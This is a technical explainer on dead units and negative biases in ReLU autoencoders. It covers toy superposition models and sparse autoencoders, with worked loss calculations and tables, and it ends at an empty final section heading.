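# Dead Features and Negative Biases in ReLU Autoencoders

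## ReLU autoencoders, biases and what it means to drop out of the loss

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input, a list of numbers, after passing it through a middle layer. Training adjusts the network's weights and biases to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the input. A ReLU autoencoder contains rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs zero when its weighted input plus a constant, the bias, is negative.

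People who study the internals of neural networks use ReLU autoencoders for two purposes. Small ones, given artificial data, serve as toy models of how a network can store many concepts in few dimensions. Much wider ones, known as sparse autoencoders (SAEs), break the activations of a language model or other network into pieces that a person can interpret. Training often pushes biases below zero in both kinds. A slightly negative bias is useful because it removes small unwanted signals, but one that is too negative for the unit's weights keeps the unit's output at zero on every input. Researchers call such a unit dead, and ordinary training can't directly change it.

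### One unit and its gradient

A ReLU unit multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products and adds its bias. The total is the unit's pre-activation, u. The unit outputs u if u is positive and zero otherwise.

Training relies on gradients. The gradient for a weight or bias is the slope of the loss as that parameter changes, and each training step moves the parameter a little way down the slope. The ReLU has a slope of its own, which is 1 where u is positive and 0 where u is negative, and this slope multiplies every training signal that passes back through the unit. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, write the updates for a single unit with input x and target d as

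w_new = w + η (d − f(u)) f′(u) x

b_new = b + η (d − f(u)) f′(u)

where f is the ReLU, f′ is its slope and η is the step size. When u is negative, f′(u) is zero and both updates vanish, however large the error d − f(u) may be.

For example, suppose a unit has one input x between 0 and 1 and should output x, with squared error as the loss. We can fix its bias at −0.5 and compare a weight of 1 with a weight of 0.4.

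| Weight | Input | Pre-activation | Output | Gradient for weight | Gradient for bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.6 | −1 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With weight 1 and bias −0.5, the unit outputs zero for inputs below 0.5, but larger inputs still train it. If all inputs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average gradient is −0.375 for the weight and −0.5 for the bias, so gradient descent raises both. A step of size 0.1 takes the weight to 1.0375 and the bias to −0.45. Further small steps bring the unit toward weight 1 and bias 0, where it reproduces its input exactly.

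With weight 0.4, even the largest input gives a pre-activation of −0.1, so the output and every gradient are always zero. Gradient descent therefore leaves the unit where it is, even though its average loss is 1/3, twice the 1/6 of the unit with weight 1. A small change to the weight would not help either, because at this bias every weight from 0 to 0.5 gives zero output and the same loss of 1/3.

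A ReLU unit normally has zero gradient on some inputs. It is dead if its pre-activation is negative on every input, which is the definition *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) uses before turning to looser counting rules. A unit that fires rarely can still learn, but slowly. Douglas and Yu analysed a single unit with normally distributed inputs and found that, near the best solution, each step multiplies the remaining error in most directions by 1 − η·P, where P is the fraction of inputs on which the unit fires. A unit that fires on 1% of inputs therefore learns about a hundred times more slowly in those directions than one that always fires, and learning stops as P goes to zero.

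### Features, superposition and interference

Both kinds of autoencoder are based on an account of how networks store information. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a feature is, loosely, a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle in an image or the mention of a particular person in a text. Each feature has a direction in the space of the network's activations. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an image network, in which the activations for a picture of an elephant plus those for a picture of a pink ball approximately equal the activations for a picture of both.

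A space of m dimensions can hold at most m features if each feature's direction is at right angles to all the others. Superposition means storing more than m features by letting their directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue as three arrows of length 1 in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart. Some information is lost, because a dark red of strength 1/3 lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red with 2/3 green and 2/3 blue. But if at most two colours may be present at once, each point represents only one mixture. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at a time.

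To read a colour back, one can measure how far the stored point extends along that colour's arrow. Pure red at strength 1 reads as 1 for red and −0.5 for each of green and blue. The two unwanted readings are interference, and because they are negative, a ReLU sets them to zero without changing the reading for red. With red and green both at full strength, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so red and green each come back at half their value. This error is tolerable if the two seldom occur together.

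Positive interference is harder to remove. In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues obtained from training, five arrows are spread evenly around the plane, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. One active feature at strength 1 gives a reading of about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and a ReLU without a bias leaves these readings unchanged. A bias of −0.31 brings them down to zero, which is the basic reason for a negative bias. The basic drawback is that it also lowers the active feature's reading from 1 to 0.69.

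### The two models

The toy model comes from Elhage and colleagues. Its input x is a list of n artificial features. Each one is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The pre-activation of output i is ‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ, plus the interference (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ from every other feature j, plus the output bias bᵢ. The loss is the sum of the squared errors (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², each multiplied by an importance Iᵢ that the experimenter chooses. A model without the ReLU does best by storing the m most important features and dropping the rest, but Elhage and colleagues found that a model with the ReLU stored more than m features when the data was sparse.

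The standard ReLU form of the sparse autoencoder appears in Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, as the baseline for their own work at OpenAI:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is a vector of activations from a network whose weights stay fixed. The entries of z are the latents, which usually far outnumber the entries of x. Each latent has a row of encoder weights, an encoder bias (its entry in b_enc) and a decoder direction (its column of W_dec). All latents share the pre-encoder bias b_pre, which the model subtracts from x before encoding and adds back after decoding. The loss is the squared length of the residual x − x̂ plus an L1 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the latents, which keeps most of them at zero. Many newer SAEs use another selection rule, such as TopK, which keeps the k largest latents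 and sets the rest to zero.

| | Toy model | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Artificial features | Activations of another network |
| Middle layer | Narrower than the input | Usually much wider than the input |
| Position of the ReLU | On the output | On the middle layer |
| Bias inside the ReLU | Output bias, one per feature | Encoder bias, one per latent |
| Target for the ReLU's output | The true feature value xᵢ | None |
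| Meaning of "dead" | An output that is zero on every input | A latent that is zero on every input |

*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) describes the SAE as inverting the map in the toy model. The toy model packs features into a small space, and the SAE is meant to recover them. If h = Wx is the packed vector, the toy model's last step, ReLU(Wᵀh + b), has the same form as an SAE's encoder. The toy model's loss compares each ReLU output with a known correct value. An SAE's latents have no correct values of their own, so its loss depends only on what they jointly reconstruct and on their total size. A "dead feature" in the toy model is therefore a different object from what many papers call a "dead feature" in an SAE.

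### Three ways of not contributing

Saying that a dead unit no longer contributes to the loss can mean that the unit adds nothing to the reconstruction, that its own parameters receive no gradient, or that the error is zero. Only the first two were true of the unit with weight 0.4. Its output and gradients were zero, but its error was as large as that of a model with no unit.

A dead feature in the toy model is in the same position. Its output x′ᵢ is always zero, so its squared error is xᵢ² on every input, and it adds Iᵢ E[xᵢ²], its importance times the mean of its squared value, to the average loss. Lowering the bias further does not change this term, so the term's gradient with respect to the bias is zero even though the feature still contributes to the loss.

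The constant that a dead feature adds can make up most of the loss. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, study a version in which exactly one feature is active at a time. For six features in two dimensions, one of their solutions arranges five features in a pentagon and leaves the sixth with no direction and a negative bias, whose exact value doesn't affect the loss. The total loss is 0.0687, and by their formula the sixth feature contributes 1/18 (about 0.0556), or about four-fifths of it. A feature with no direction can have a slightly lower loss if its bias is positive, because it then always outputs its average value. Such a mean-predicting feature is not dead in the sense used here.

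In the toy model, no gradient passes through a silent output i, so its bias stays fixed, but the column Wᵢ can still change. When feature i is active, it interferes with the other outputs through Wᵢ, so their errors can still update Wᵢ.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, observed this directly in a model with separate encoder and decoder weights, 16 features and four hidden dimensions. They first held the encoder fixed and trained the model to suppress one feature's output. That output then scored 0.505 at separating inputs with the feature from inputs without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring a single bias to its old value raised the score to 0.815, so most of the missing ability remained below the ReLU's threshold. They then unfroze the encoder in 30 such models and trained only the other 15 outputs. The average length of the suppressed feature's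 encoder column fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they repeated this with the feature set to zero in all inputs, the column's length did not change. Gradients from other outputs therefore do reach a silent feature, but in this experiment they shrank its encoder column almost to zero.

A dead latent in an SAE has a value of zero, so its decoder direction adds nothing to x̂ and the latent adds nothing to the L1 penalty. Its encoder weights and bias get no gradient because the slope of the ReLU is zero, and its decoder direction gets none because that gradient is proportional to the latent's value. Deleting the latent would therefore leave the loss unchanged, whereas deleting a dead feature from the toy model's data would lower the loss by Iᵢ E[xᵢ²].

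Whatever the dead latent might have explained stays in the residual unless other latents explain it. The loss has no separate term for this omission, so the added error is hard to attribute to any one latent. Gao and colleagues report substantially worse reconstruction when many latents are dead, but the number of dead units is still a poor measure of the error. Outside autoencoders, Norton describes a game-playing network that finished at 18.8 points in Pong, where the maximum is 21, even though only three of the 64 units in one layer stayed alive.

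A dead unit can become active again if something else changes its input. In ordinary networks the earlier layers keep training, and *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) notes that ReLU units often go inactive at some point but rarely stay inactive throughout training. An SAE has no earlier layers in training, because the network that supplies its activations is fixed. According to Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input can recover only through the shared pre-encoder bias, which the live latents and the reconstruction error continue to change. When they froze that bias in an experiment with artificial activations, those latents stayed dead until training ended.

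## The exact loss of the toy model: why a negative bias pays and when a feature goes silent

The toy model is small enough that we can write out its exact loss when features are rare. The formula shows why output biases fall and under what conditions a feature's output stays at zero.

### Splitting the loss by the number of active features

In the data of Elhage and colleagues, each of the n features is zero with probability S, independently of the others. An input is therefore empty with probability Sⁿ, and a given feature appears alone with probability (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹. Sorting the inputs this way splits the loss into

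L = SⁿL₀ + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + (1 − S)ⁿLₙ

where Lₖ collects the inputs with exactly k active features. Sparse data puts nearly all the weight on the first two terms. In one of their pentagon experiments, each of five features was active 5% of the time, so about 77% of inputs were empty, 20% had one active feature and 2% had more.

The term L₀ depends only on the biases. On an empty input, every pre-activation equals its bias, so output i is ReLU(bᵢ). The correct output is zero, so L₀ is the sum of ReLU(bᵢ)², and negative biases add nothing to it.

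The term for one active feature has two parts:

L₁ = Σᵢ ∫ Iᵢ (xᵢ − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + bᵢ))² dxᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ∫ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ)² dxᵢ

with each integral running from 0 to 1. The first sum measures how accurately the active feature comes back. The second measures what appears at the outputs of absent features, which should all be zero. As in the earlier examples, the ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative bias also removes small positive interference. Such a bias therefore costs nothing on empty inputs, reduces the second sum, and does harm only in the first.

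Importance multiplies both kinds of error at an output by the same factor, so for fixed weights it scales the output's whole loss without changing its best bias.

### The closed form

Chen and colleagues make all importances equal and keep only L₁. Every feature is equally likely to be the active one, and its value is uniform between 0 and 1. Every integral can then be solved, and their Lemma 3.1 gives the loss as L = H/(3n), where n is the number of features (c in their notation) and H is a sum of one term Hᵢ for each output. They include the factor of 3 so that an output that is always zero contributes 1 to H, because its average squared error when its feature is active is ∫x² dx = 1/3.

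Output i has bias b, squared norm g = ‖Wᵢ‖², and overlap a = Wᵢ·Wⱼ with another feature j. If b is zero or negative and feature j is active with value x, the output is ReLU(ax + b). This is positive only if a is greater than −b, and then only for x between −b/a and 1. The integral of (ax + b)² over that range is (a + b)³/(3a), so feature j adds (a + b)³/a to Hᵢ.

Now suppose that feature i itself is active. The output stays at zero until x reaches −b/g, and up to that point the error is x. Beyond it the error is x − gx − b. Adding the integrals of the two squared errors and multiplying by 3 gives

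(1 − g)² − 3(1 − g)b + 3b² + b³/g² + b³/g

which simplifies to 3b² + 2b³ for a column of length 1. If −b is at least g, the output never responds to its own feature and the contribution is 1.

With a positive bias, the output is on at x = 0. It stays on for every x unless the overlap is negative and larger in size than b, in which case it falls to zero at x = b/|a|.

| Bias | Active feature | Condition | Contribution to Hᵢ |
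|---|---|---|---|
| b ≤ 0 | Another, with overlap a | a > −b | (a + b)³/a |
| b ≤ 0 | Another, with overlap a | a ≤ −b | 0 |
| b ≤ 0 | Its own | g > −b | (1 − g)² − 3(1 − g)b + 3b² + b³/g² + b³/g |
| b ≤ 0 | Its own | g ≤ −b | 1 |
| b > 0 | Another, with overlap a | a ≥ −b | a² + 3ab + 3b² |
| b > 0 | Another, with overlap a | a < −b | b³/\|a\| |
| b > 0 | Its own | always | (1 − g)² − 3(1 − g)b + 3b² |

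The lemma as printed in the paper has Wᵢ·Wᵢ in the condition for the b³/|a| case. This should be Wᵢ·Wⱼ, as in the appendix proof.

### Why the bias falls

When a feature is stored at length 1 with bias b, its own error is 3b² + 2b³, which has zero slope at b = 0. Each positive overlap a contributes (a + b)³/a, which has slope 3a at b = 0. Lowering the bias from zero to −ε, for small ε, therefore reduces the error by about 3aε for each neighbour with a positive overlap and adds about 3ε² to the feature's own error. The reduction is proportional to ε and the increase to ε², so some negative bias is always better than none, however small the overlap.

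With a single overlap of 0.1, for example, lowering the bias from 0 to −0.01 reduces the interference term from 0.0100 to 0.0073. The feature's own error rises from 0 to 0.0003, about a ninth of the reduction in interference. The toy model's loss has no sparsity penalty; in an SAE, that penalty puts further downward pressure on the encoder biases.

The argument changes for a column shorter than 1, because the model then reconstructs the feature too weakly and a higher bias would help. At b = 0 the slope of Hᵢ is 3(g − 1 + the sum of the positive overlaps). Gradient descent lowers the bias if g and the positive overlaps add up to more than 1, which means the output is too large on average over the inputs that turn it on. It raises the bias if they add up to less than 1.

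### The pentagon and the hexagon

In the pentagon, with columns of length 1 and zero bias, each feature overlaps each of its two neighbours by 0.309, so Hᵢ is 2 × 0.309² = 0.191, all of it interference.

A bias of −0.309 removes all of the interference but raises the feature's own error to 0.227, which is worse than using no bias. If the columns stay at length 1, the best bias is −0.125, where Hᵢ is 0.083. Training can do better by also lengthening the columns, which restores some of the strength that the bias removes. Chen and colleagues solved for the point where every slope is zero and obtained a length of 1.17046 and a bias of −0.28230.

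| Column length | Bias | Own error | Interference | Hᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| 1 | −0.125 | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 1 | −0.309 | 0.227 | 0 | 0.227 |
| 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.034 | 0.013 | 0.0475 |

At the solution in the last row, g is 1.370 and the overlap with each neighbour is 0.423. An active feature with value x is reconstructed as 1.370x − 0.282, or as zero if x is below 0.206. The reconstruction is too low for x up to about 0.76 and too high above that, reaching 1.09 at x = 1. A neighbour's output stays at zero until x reaches 0.667 and is at most 0.141.

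Elhage and colleagues saw the same compensation in their trained pentagons, which had a slight negative bias and longer columns. They give the length as 1/(1 − bᵢ), which does not fit these numbers. At a bias of −0.282, the formula gives 0.78, which is shorter than 1. With the opposite sign for the bias, which they use elsewhere in the paper, it gives 1.39, close to the squared length of 1.37.

With six features and the sixth silent, H is 5 × 0.0475 + 1, or 1.237. Dividing by 3n = 18 gives the loss of 0.0687 quoted earlier.

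The hexagon represents all six features. Neighbours are 60 degrees apart, so each overlap is half of g, and the length has to rise to 1.32053 and the bias has to fall to −0.61814. Each feature is represented less accurately than in the pentagon. Its own error is 0.107, its interference is 0.037, and the model outputs zero for any value below 0.354. But the six terms of 0.1446 add up to only 0.867, which gives a loss of 0.04819.

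Chen and colleagues give the same figures for larger polygons, which makes it possible to price each additional feature.

| Features in the polygon | Column length | Bias | Smallest value read as more than zero | Their total in H | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 5 | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.206 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| 6 | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.354 | 0.867 | 0.630 |
| 7 | 1.448 | −0.967 | 0.461 | 1.749 | 0.881 |
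| 8 | 1.550 | −1.291 | 0.537 | 2.773 | 1.024 |

Leaving a feature silent adds 1 to H. Representing the fifth, sixth or seventh feature adds less than that, but representing the eighth adds 1.024. With eight features in two dimensions, a heptagon with one silent feature therefore has a slightly lower loss (0.1145) than the octagon that represents all eight (0.1155), so a silent feature is part of the better solution, at least among regular polygons. With six features, a silent feature is a defect, because the hexagon that represents all six has a much lower loss.

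### When an output is silent

The largest pre-activation that output i can reach is ‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ when its own feature is active and Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bᵢ when feature j is. With one active feature at a time, the output is therefore silent on every input exactly when

−bᵢ ≥ ‖Wᵢ‖² and −bᵢ ≥ Wᵢ·Wⱼ for every other feature j.

Hᵢ is then the constant 1, and this term has no slope in any direction unless a parameter sits exactly on the boundary.

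If only the first condition holds, the output responds to other features but not to its own. Hᵢ is then 1 plus some interference terms, each of which shrinks as the bias falls. Gradient descent can only lower the bias further, which pushes the output towards silence, unless the column grows long enough for the output to respond to its own feature again.

An output that still responds to the largest values of its own feature is pulled in the other direction, but the pull weakens as the output nears silence. If t = −b/g is the value at which the output switches on, the slope of the feature's own error near t = 1 is about −6(1 − t). This is −0.6 at t = 0.9 but only −0.06 at t = 0.99. The pull weakens because the output learns only from the inputs that switch it on, which also explains Douglas and Yu's finding that rarely firing units learn slowly.

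The column of a silent feature can still change, as it did in Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri's experiment. In the closed form, feature i excites output j whenever Wᵢ·Wⱼ is greater than −bⱼ. The resulting error grows with the overlap, so gradient descent moves Wᵢ away from Wⱼ until the overlap drops below the threshold. The loss becomes independent of all of feature i's parameters only if, in addition to the two conditions above,

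Wᵢ·Wⱼ ≤ −bⱼ for every other feature j,

where the other biases are zero or negative.

Chen and colleagues leave out this last condition in an informal guide to their solutions. They allow the silent sixth column of the pentagon to be any vector shorter than both √|b′| and √0.282, where b′ is the sixth bias and −0.282 is the bias of the other five. That permits lengths up to 0.531. But a sixth column of length 0.5 pointing along one of the five has an overlap of 0.585 with it, well over 0.282, and by their own lemma this adds 0.0475 to H, as much as an extra pentagon feature. The correct limit is 0.241 for a column aligned with one of the five and 0.298 for one midway between two of them. The sixth bias must also be at least as negative as the column's overlaps with the five.

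In the square, four columns of length 1 point in both directions along the two axes, and all biases are zero. The overlaps between columns are zero or negative, so the threshold for silence depends only on a column's length, and an output goes silent once its bias drops below minus the squared length of its column. Chen and colleagues call such an output a "dead" neuron and note that the square then represents only three features.

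Raising the sixth bias a little in the pentagon would not revive the sixth feature either if its column is short. Whatever direction a column of length ℓ points in, one of the five vertices lies within 36 degrees of it. The column's overlap with that vertex is therefore at least 0.947ℓ, which exceeds its squared length ℓ² whenever ℓ is below 0.947. As the bias rises towards zero, the sixth output responds to a neighbour before its own feature, and the slope of the loss pushes the bias back down.

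### An unlearned feature on either side of zero

A feature with a column of exactly zero has no overlaps, and its output is the constant ReLU(b). If b is positive, the feature's own error is 1 − 3b + 3b², and each of the other n − 1 features adds 3b², because the output is wrong by b whenever one of them is active. Together they make

Hᵢ = 1 − 3b + 3nb²

which is lowest at b = 1/(2n). This is the feature's mean, since it is active on 1/n of the inputs with an average value of 1/2. If b is negative, Hᵢ is 1 whatever the value of b.

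| Sixth feature | Its bias | H₆ | Loss of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, beside a pentagon | any negative value | 1 | 0.06874 |
| Mean-predicting, beside a pentagon | 1/12 | 0.875 | 0.06180 |
| Part of a hexagon | −0.618 | 0.145 | 0.04819 |

The silent state's loss is higher than the mean-predicting state's by 0.00694, which is 1/(4n²), the square of the feature's mean. Yet no gradient leads from the silent state to the mean-predicting one. The slope in b is −3 just above zero, which drives the bias up towards 1/12, but it is 0 below zero, so a bias of −0.001 or −10 stays where it is.

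When a feature's column is zero, small gradient steps do not take its bias from positive to negative, because they increase the bias when it is just above zero. The bias can still end up negative if it starts negative, or if interference pushes it down while the column is nonzero and the column shrinks afterwards.

Training can also get stuck at the mean-predicting state, but for a different reason: the gradients around it are nonzero and lead back to it. If the sixth feature gains a short column of length ℓ, interference from the five pentagon features adds about 3.42ℓ² to H₆, while better reconstruction of the sixth feature subtracts only 1.75ℓ². Chen and colleagues confirmed that every small change to this solution raises the loss, except rotating all the columns together. Training can therefore stop at either pentagon state before reaching the hexagon, and both are among the states where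 training runs pause.

Chen and colleagues use the local learning coefficient to compare how much volume the two solutions occupy in parameter space. For these solutions, the coefficient is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. It is 8.5 for the mean-predicting pentagon and 7 for the silent one, whose sixth feature has two weights and a bias that can vary freely.

This matters in a Bayesian analysis, which assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters given the data. A solution has more total probability when more of the settings near it have almost the same loss, and a lower loss outweighs this only when there are enough training examples. For six features, the theory predicted that the hexagon would become more probable than the silent pentagon at about 600 examples. Samples from the actual distribution showed the change between 600 and 700.

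Guo and colleagues derive the loss from an unlearned feature in a more general case, where any number of features can be active. If a feature is active with probability p and has average value v̄ and variance σᵥ² when active, its best constant output is pv̄, which leaves an error of p(v̄² + σᵥ²) − p²v̄². A silent feature, whose output is always zero, adds p²v̄² to that error.

In their trained models, the biases of unlearned features typically settled below zero, which they attribute to the missing gradient. They call the extra loss negligible, which is true in large models. With 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on average, the extra loss is about 0.4% of a silent feature's error, compared with 12.5% in the six-feature model above.

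### What one active feature at a time leaves out

The closed form ignores empty inputs, which would increase the loss from positive biases, and inputs with several active features, which change the result more. Number the pentagon's features 1 to 5 around the circle and let 1 and 3 both be active at full strength. Their overlap is −1.108, so each has a pre-activation of 1.370 − 1.108 − 0.282 = −0.02 and an output of zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, is absent, but interference from both gives it an output of 2 × 0.423 − 0.282 = 0.56. The model therefore outputs a positive value only for an absent feature. Negative interference is harmless only at the output of an absent feature, and a negative bias makes it worse at the output of a present one.

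Elhage and colleagues point out that trained models often arrange features so that each interferes with only a few others. This makes such collisions rarer and gives the one-active term more relative weight.

Several active features also make silence harder to achieve. Positive overlaps now add up, so if every combination of features can occur, output i is silent on all inputs only when

−bᵢ ≥ ‖Wᵢ‖² + the sum of all positive overlaps Wᵢ·Wⱼ.

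A bias that silences an output in the closed form may still let it fire occasionally on inputs with many active features. The column Wᵢ is also less free, because whenever feature i is active together with a feature j whose output is on, the overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ shifts that output, even if the overlap is negative or small.

The case for a negative bias survives in models with many active features. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, studied large models with separate encoder and decoder weights and identical, independent features. So many small overlaps contribute to each output that their sum behaves like normally distributed noise ν. The output is then ReLU(g(x + ν) + b), where g is the gain from a feature to its own output, and the loss per feature is

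L = (1 − p)L_off + pL_on

where p is the probability that the feature is active. L_off is the average of ReLU(gν + b)², the noise that gets through when the feature is absent. It has a positive slope at b = 0, so lowering the bias again brings a gain of first order.

In one trained model with 512 features, each active 4.5% of the time, all biases were close to −0.18 and all gains were close to 1.29. None of the features was silent, so a negative bias alone does not mean that a feature is dead.

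The best bias is more negative when the interference is stronger. For a wide model that represents every feature, Guo and colleagues find that the best bias is, to leading order, −σ√(2 log(n/E)), where E is the average number of active features and σ is the standard deviation of the interference. With 50 of 10,000 features active, this is about 3.3 standard deviations below zero. As the hidden space gets wider, the interference shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, and the best bias moves toward zero at the same rate.

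Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved a related result for inputs that are either 0 or 1. They required only that the outputs be positive for exactly the active features. If the columns are spread evenly enough, a small negative bias achieves this with high probability for random inputs with up to the order of m/log n active features. The theorem is more about which features are active than how accurately their values are recovered.

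Chen and colleagues' features are also all equally frequent. When frequencies differ, each contribution to an output's loss is weighted by how often the active feature occurs, so a rare feature's output receives interference from its neighbours far more often than the feature itself appears. In the pentagon with columns of length 1, the best bias for a feature ten times rarer than its neighbours is −0.235, compared with −0.125 when all features are equally frequent.

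In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) analysed the one-active loss with unequal frequencies. They found that the best biases are small, negative and about the same size as the overlaps, but they found no closed formula for them. Guo and colleagues' calculations for slightly unequal frequencies agree on the direction: more frequent features get more of the hidden space and less negative biases. When there is not enough space for all features, the rare ones tend to go unrepresented.

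Even equally frequent features can go unrepresented if the model is too narrow. In the analysis of Guo and colleagues, leaving a feature out adds a fixed loss, whereas representing it adds a loss that grows with the number of active features and falls with the width m. Below a critical width of the order of E log(n/E), the best solution gives some features a full column and the others almost none. With n = 10,000 features and E = 50 active, their leading-order formula gives a critical width of about 265 dimensions. This is twice the width at which representing a feature and dropping it would produce equal loss at that feature alone, because each added feature also increases the interference at all the others, as the eighth feature did in the octagon.

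## Why sparsity penalties push encoder biases down

Interference pushes encoder biases down in a sparse autoencoder, as it does output biases in the toy model. The L1 penalty also pushes them down, because every positive activation increases the penalty, whether or not that activation improves the reconstruction.

### The gradient for one encoder bias

The loss of the ReLU SAE is ‖r‖² + λΣz, averaged over inputs, where r is the residual x − x̂. Take one latent j with pre-activation u_j, encoder bias b_j and a decoder direction d_j of length 1, and raise its bias slightly. On inputs where the latent is silent, nothing changes. On inputs where it fires, its activation rises by as much as the bias. The penalty then grows at rate λ, and the squared error changes at rate −2r·d_j, because the reconstruction moves along d_j. Averaging over all inputs gives

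∂L/∂b_j = E[(λ − 2r·d_j) · 1(u_j > 0)] = P_j(λ − 2ρ_j)

where P_j is the fraction of inputs on which the latent fires and ρ_j is the average of r·d_j over those inputs. In other words, ρ_j measures how much of the latent's own direction is still missing from the reconstruction when it fires.

Gradient descent lowers the bias when ρ_j is below λ/2 and raises it when ρ_j is above λ/2. A latent that keeps firing can therefore settle only where ρ_j equals λ/2. Without the penalty, it would settle where ρ_j is zero.

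The residual depends partly on the latent's own activation. Over the inputs where latent j fires, let z̄_j be its average activation and let m_j be the average amount that the other latents leave unexplained along d_j. Then ρ_j = m_j − z̄_j, and the latent's average activation settles at m_j − λ/2.

If the decoder direction is useless, m_j is zero and the gradient is P_j(λ + 2z̄_j). This is positive as long as the latent fires on any input, so the bias keeps falling. With N training inputs, P_j is at least 1/N until the latent stops firing, so the gradient is at least λ/N until then. If the encoder weights stay fixed, the latent stops firing after a finite number of steps, and its gradient is then exactly zero. The same happens to a latent whose direction is somewhat useful if m_j is at most λ/2 at every bias.

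In practice the weights change too. The gradient for the encoder weights is the same average as for the bias, with each term multiplied by x − b_pre, and the decoder direction moves toward the residuals of the inputs that activate the latent most. A latent with a poor direction stays alive if these updates make the direction useful before the bias falls so low that the latent stops activating.

### One feature of varying strength

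In the simplest case, the input is x = s·d, where d is the direction of a single feature and s is its strength, which varies from input to input. The latent's encoder weights and decoder direction both equal d, and b_pre is zero. The loss for an activation z is (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is smaller than λ/2. A ReLU with weight 1 and bias −λ/2 outputs exactly this z for every s.

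For λ = 0.2, the best bias is −0.1:

| Strength s | Activation at bias 0 | Loss at bias 0 | Activation at bias −0.1 | Loss at bias −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.90 | 0.190 |

The bias lowers every positive activation by 0.1, which is a tenth of the strongest activation but a third of the activation for s = 0.3.

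For a bias b of zero or less, the gradient in this example is (λ + 2b) times the fraction of inputs where the feature's strength s is above −b. Starting from zero, the bias falls towards −λ/2 and stops there if some inputs have a strength above λ/2. If the greatest strength is at most λ/2, the latent stops activating as the bias falls. How often the feature occurs affects only how fast the bias falls.

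When a latent dies this way, zero activation gives the lowest possible loss, because any positive activation would add more to the penalty than it removed from the squared error. The sixth feature beside the pentagon was also inactive, but in that case a much better solution existed and no gradient led to it.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, obtained the same threshold without using a bias. They considered a feature that is either absent or present at a fixed strength g, and found that the best activation when it is present is g − cd/2, where c is their penalty weight and d is the number of input dimensions. If g is below cd/2, the best activation is zero. Here cd corresponds to λ, because they average the squared error over dimensions instead of summing it. Either a smaller encoder weight or a bias can produce this reduction when the strength is fixed,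 but only a bias subtracts the same amount each time when the strength varies.

*Saturating Auto-Encoders* (Goroshin and LeCun, 2013) made the connection between a biased ReLU and an L1 penalty earlier. It described a ReLU with an encoder bias as a one-sided shrink function, which subtracts a constant and sets any negative result to zero. It also pointed out that an L1 penalty leaves the scale of the activations undetermined. Halving every activation and doubling the decoder weights halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so the λ/2 result requires decoder directions of fixed length. The threshold is λ in papers that use half the squared error as their loss.

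Interference lowers the best bias further. Suppose the feature appears at strength 1 on a fraction p of inputs. On another fraction q, a different feature that other latents already reconstruct exactly raises this latent's pre-activation by 0.3. With λ = 0.2 and fixed weights, the best bias is −0.1 − 0.3q/(p + q), with a minimum of −0.3, where the false activations stop. This gives −0.25 when q = p and −0.3 when q = 3p. Latents for rare features, which have small p, therefore tend to need lower biases, as rare features do in the toy model.

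Interference can also kill a latent whose feature is well above the λ/2 threshold. If the feature in this example had a strength of 0.25 and the false case were three times as common, the gradient would lower the bias until the latent stopped responding to its own feature, at −0.25, and then stopped firing altogether, at −0.3.

### Shrinkage in trained models

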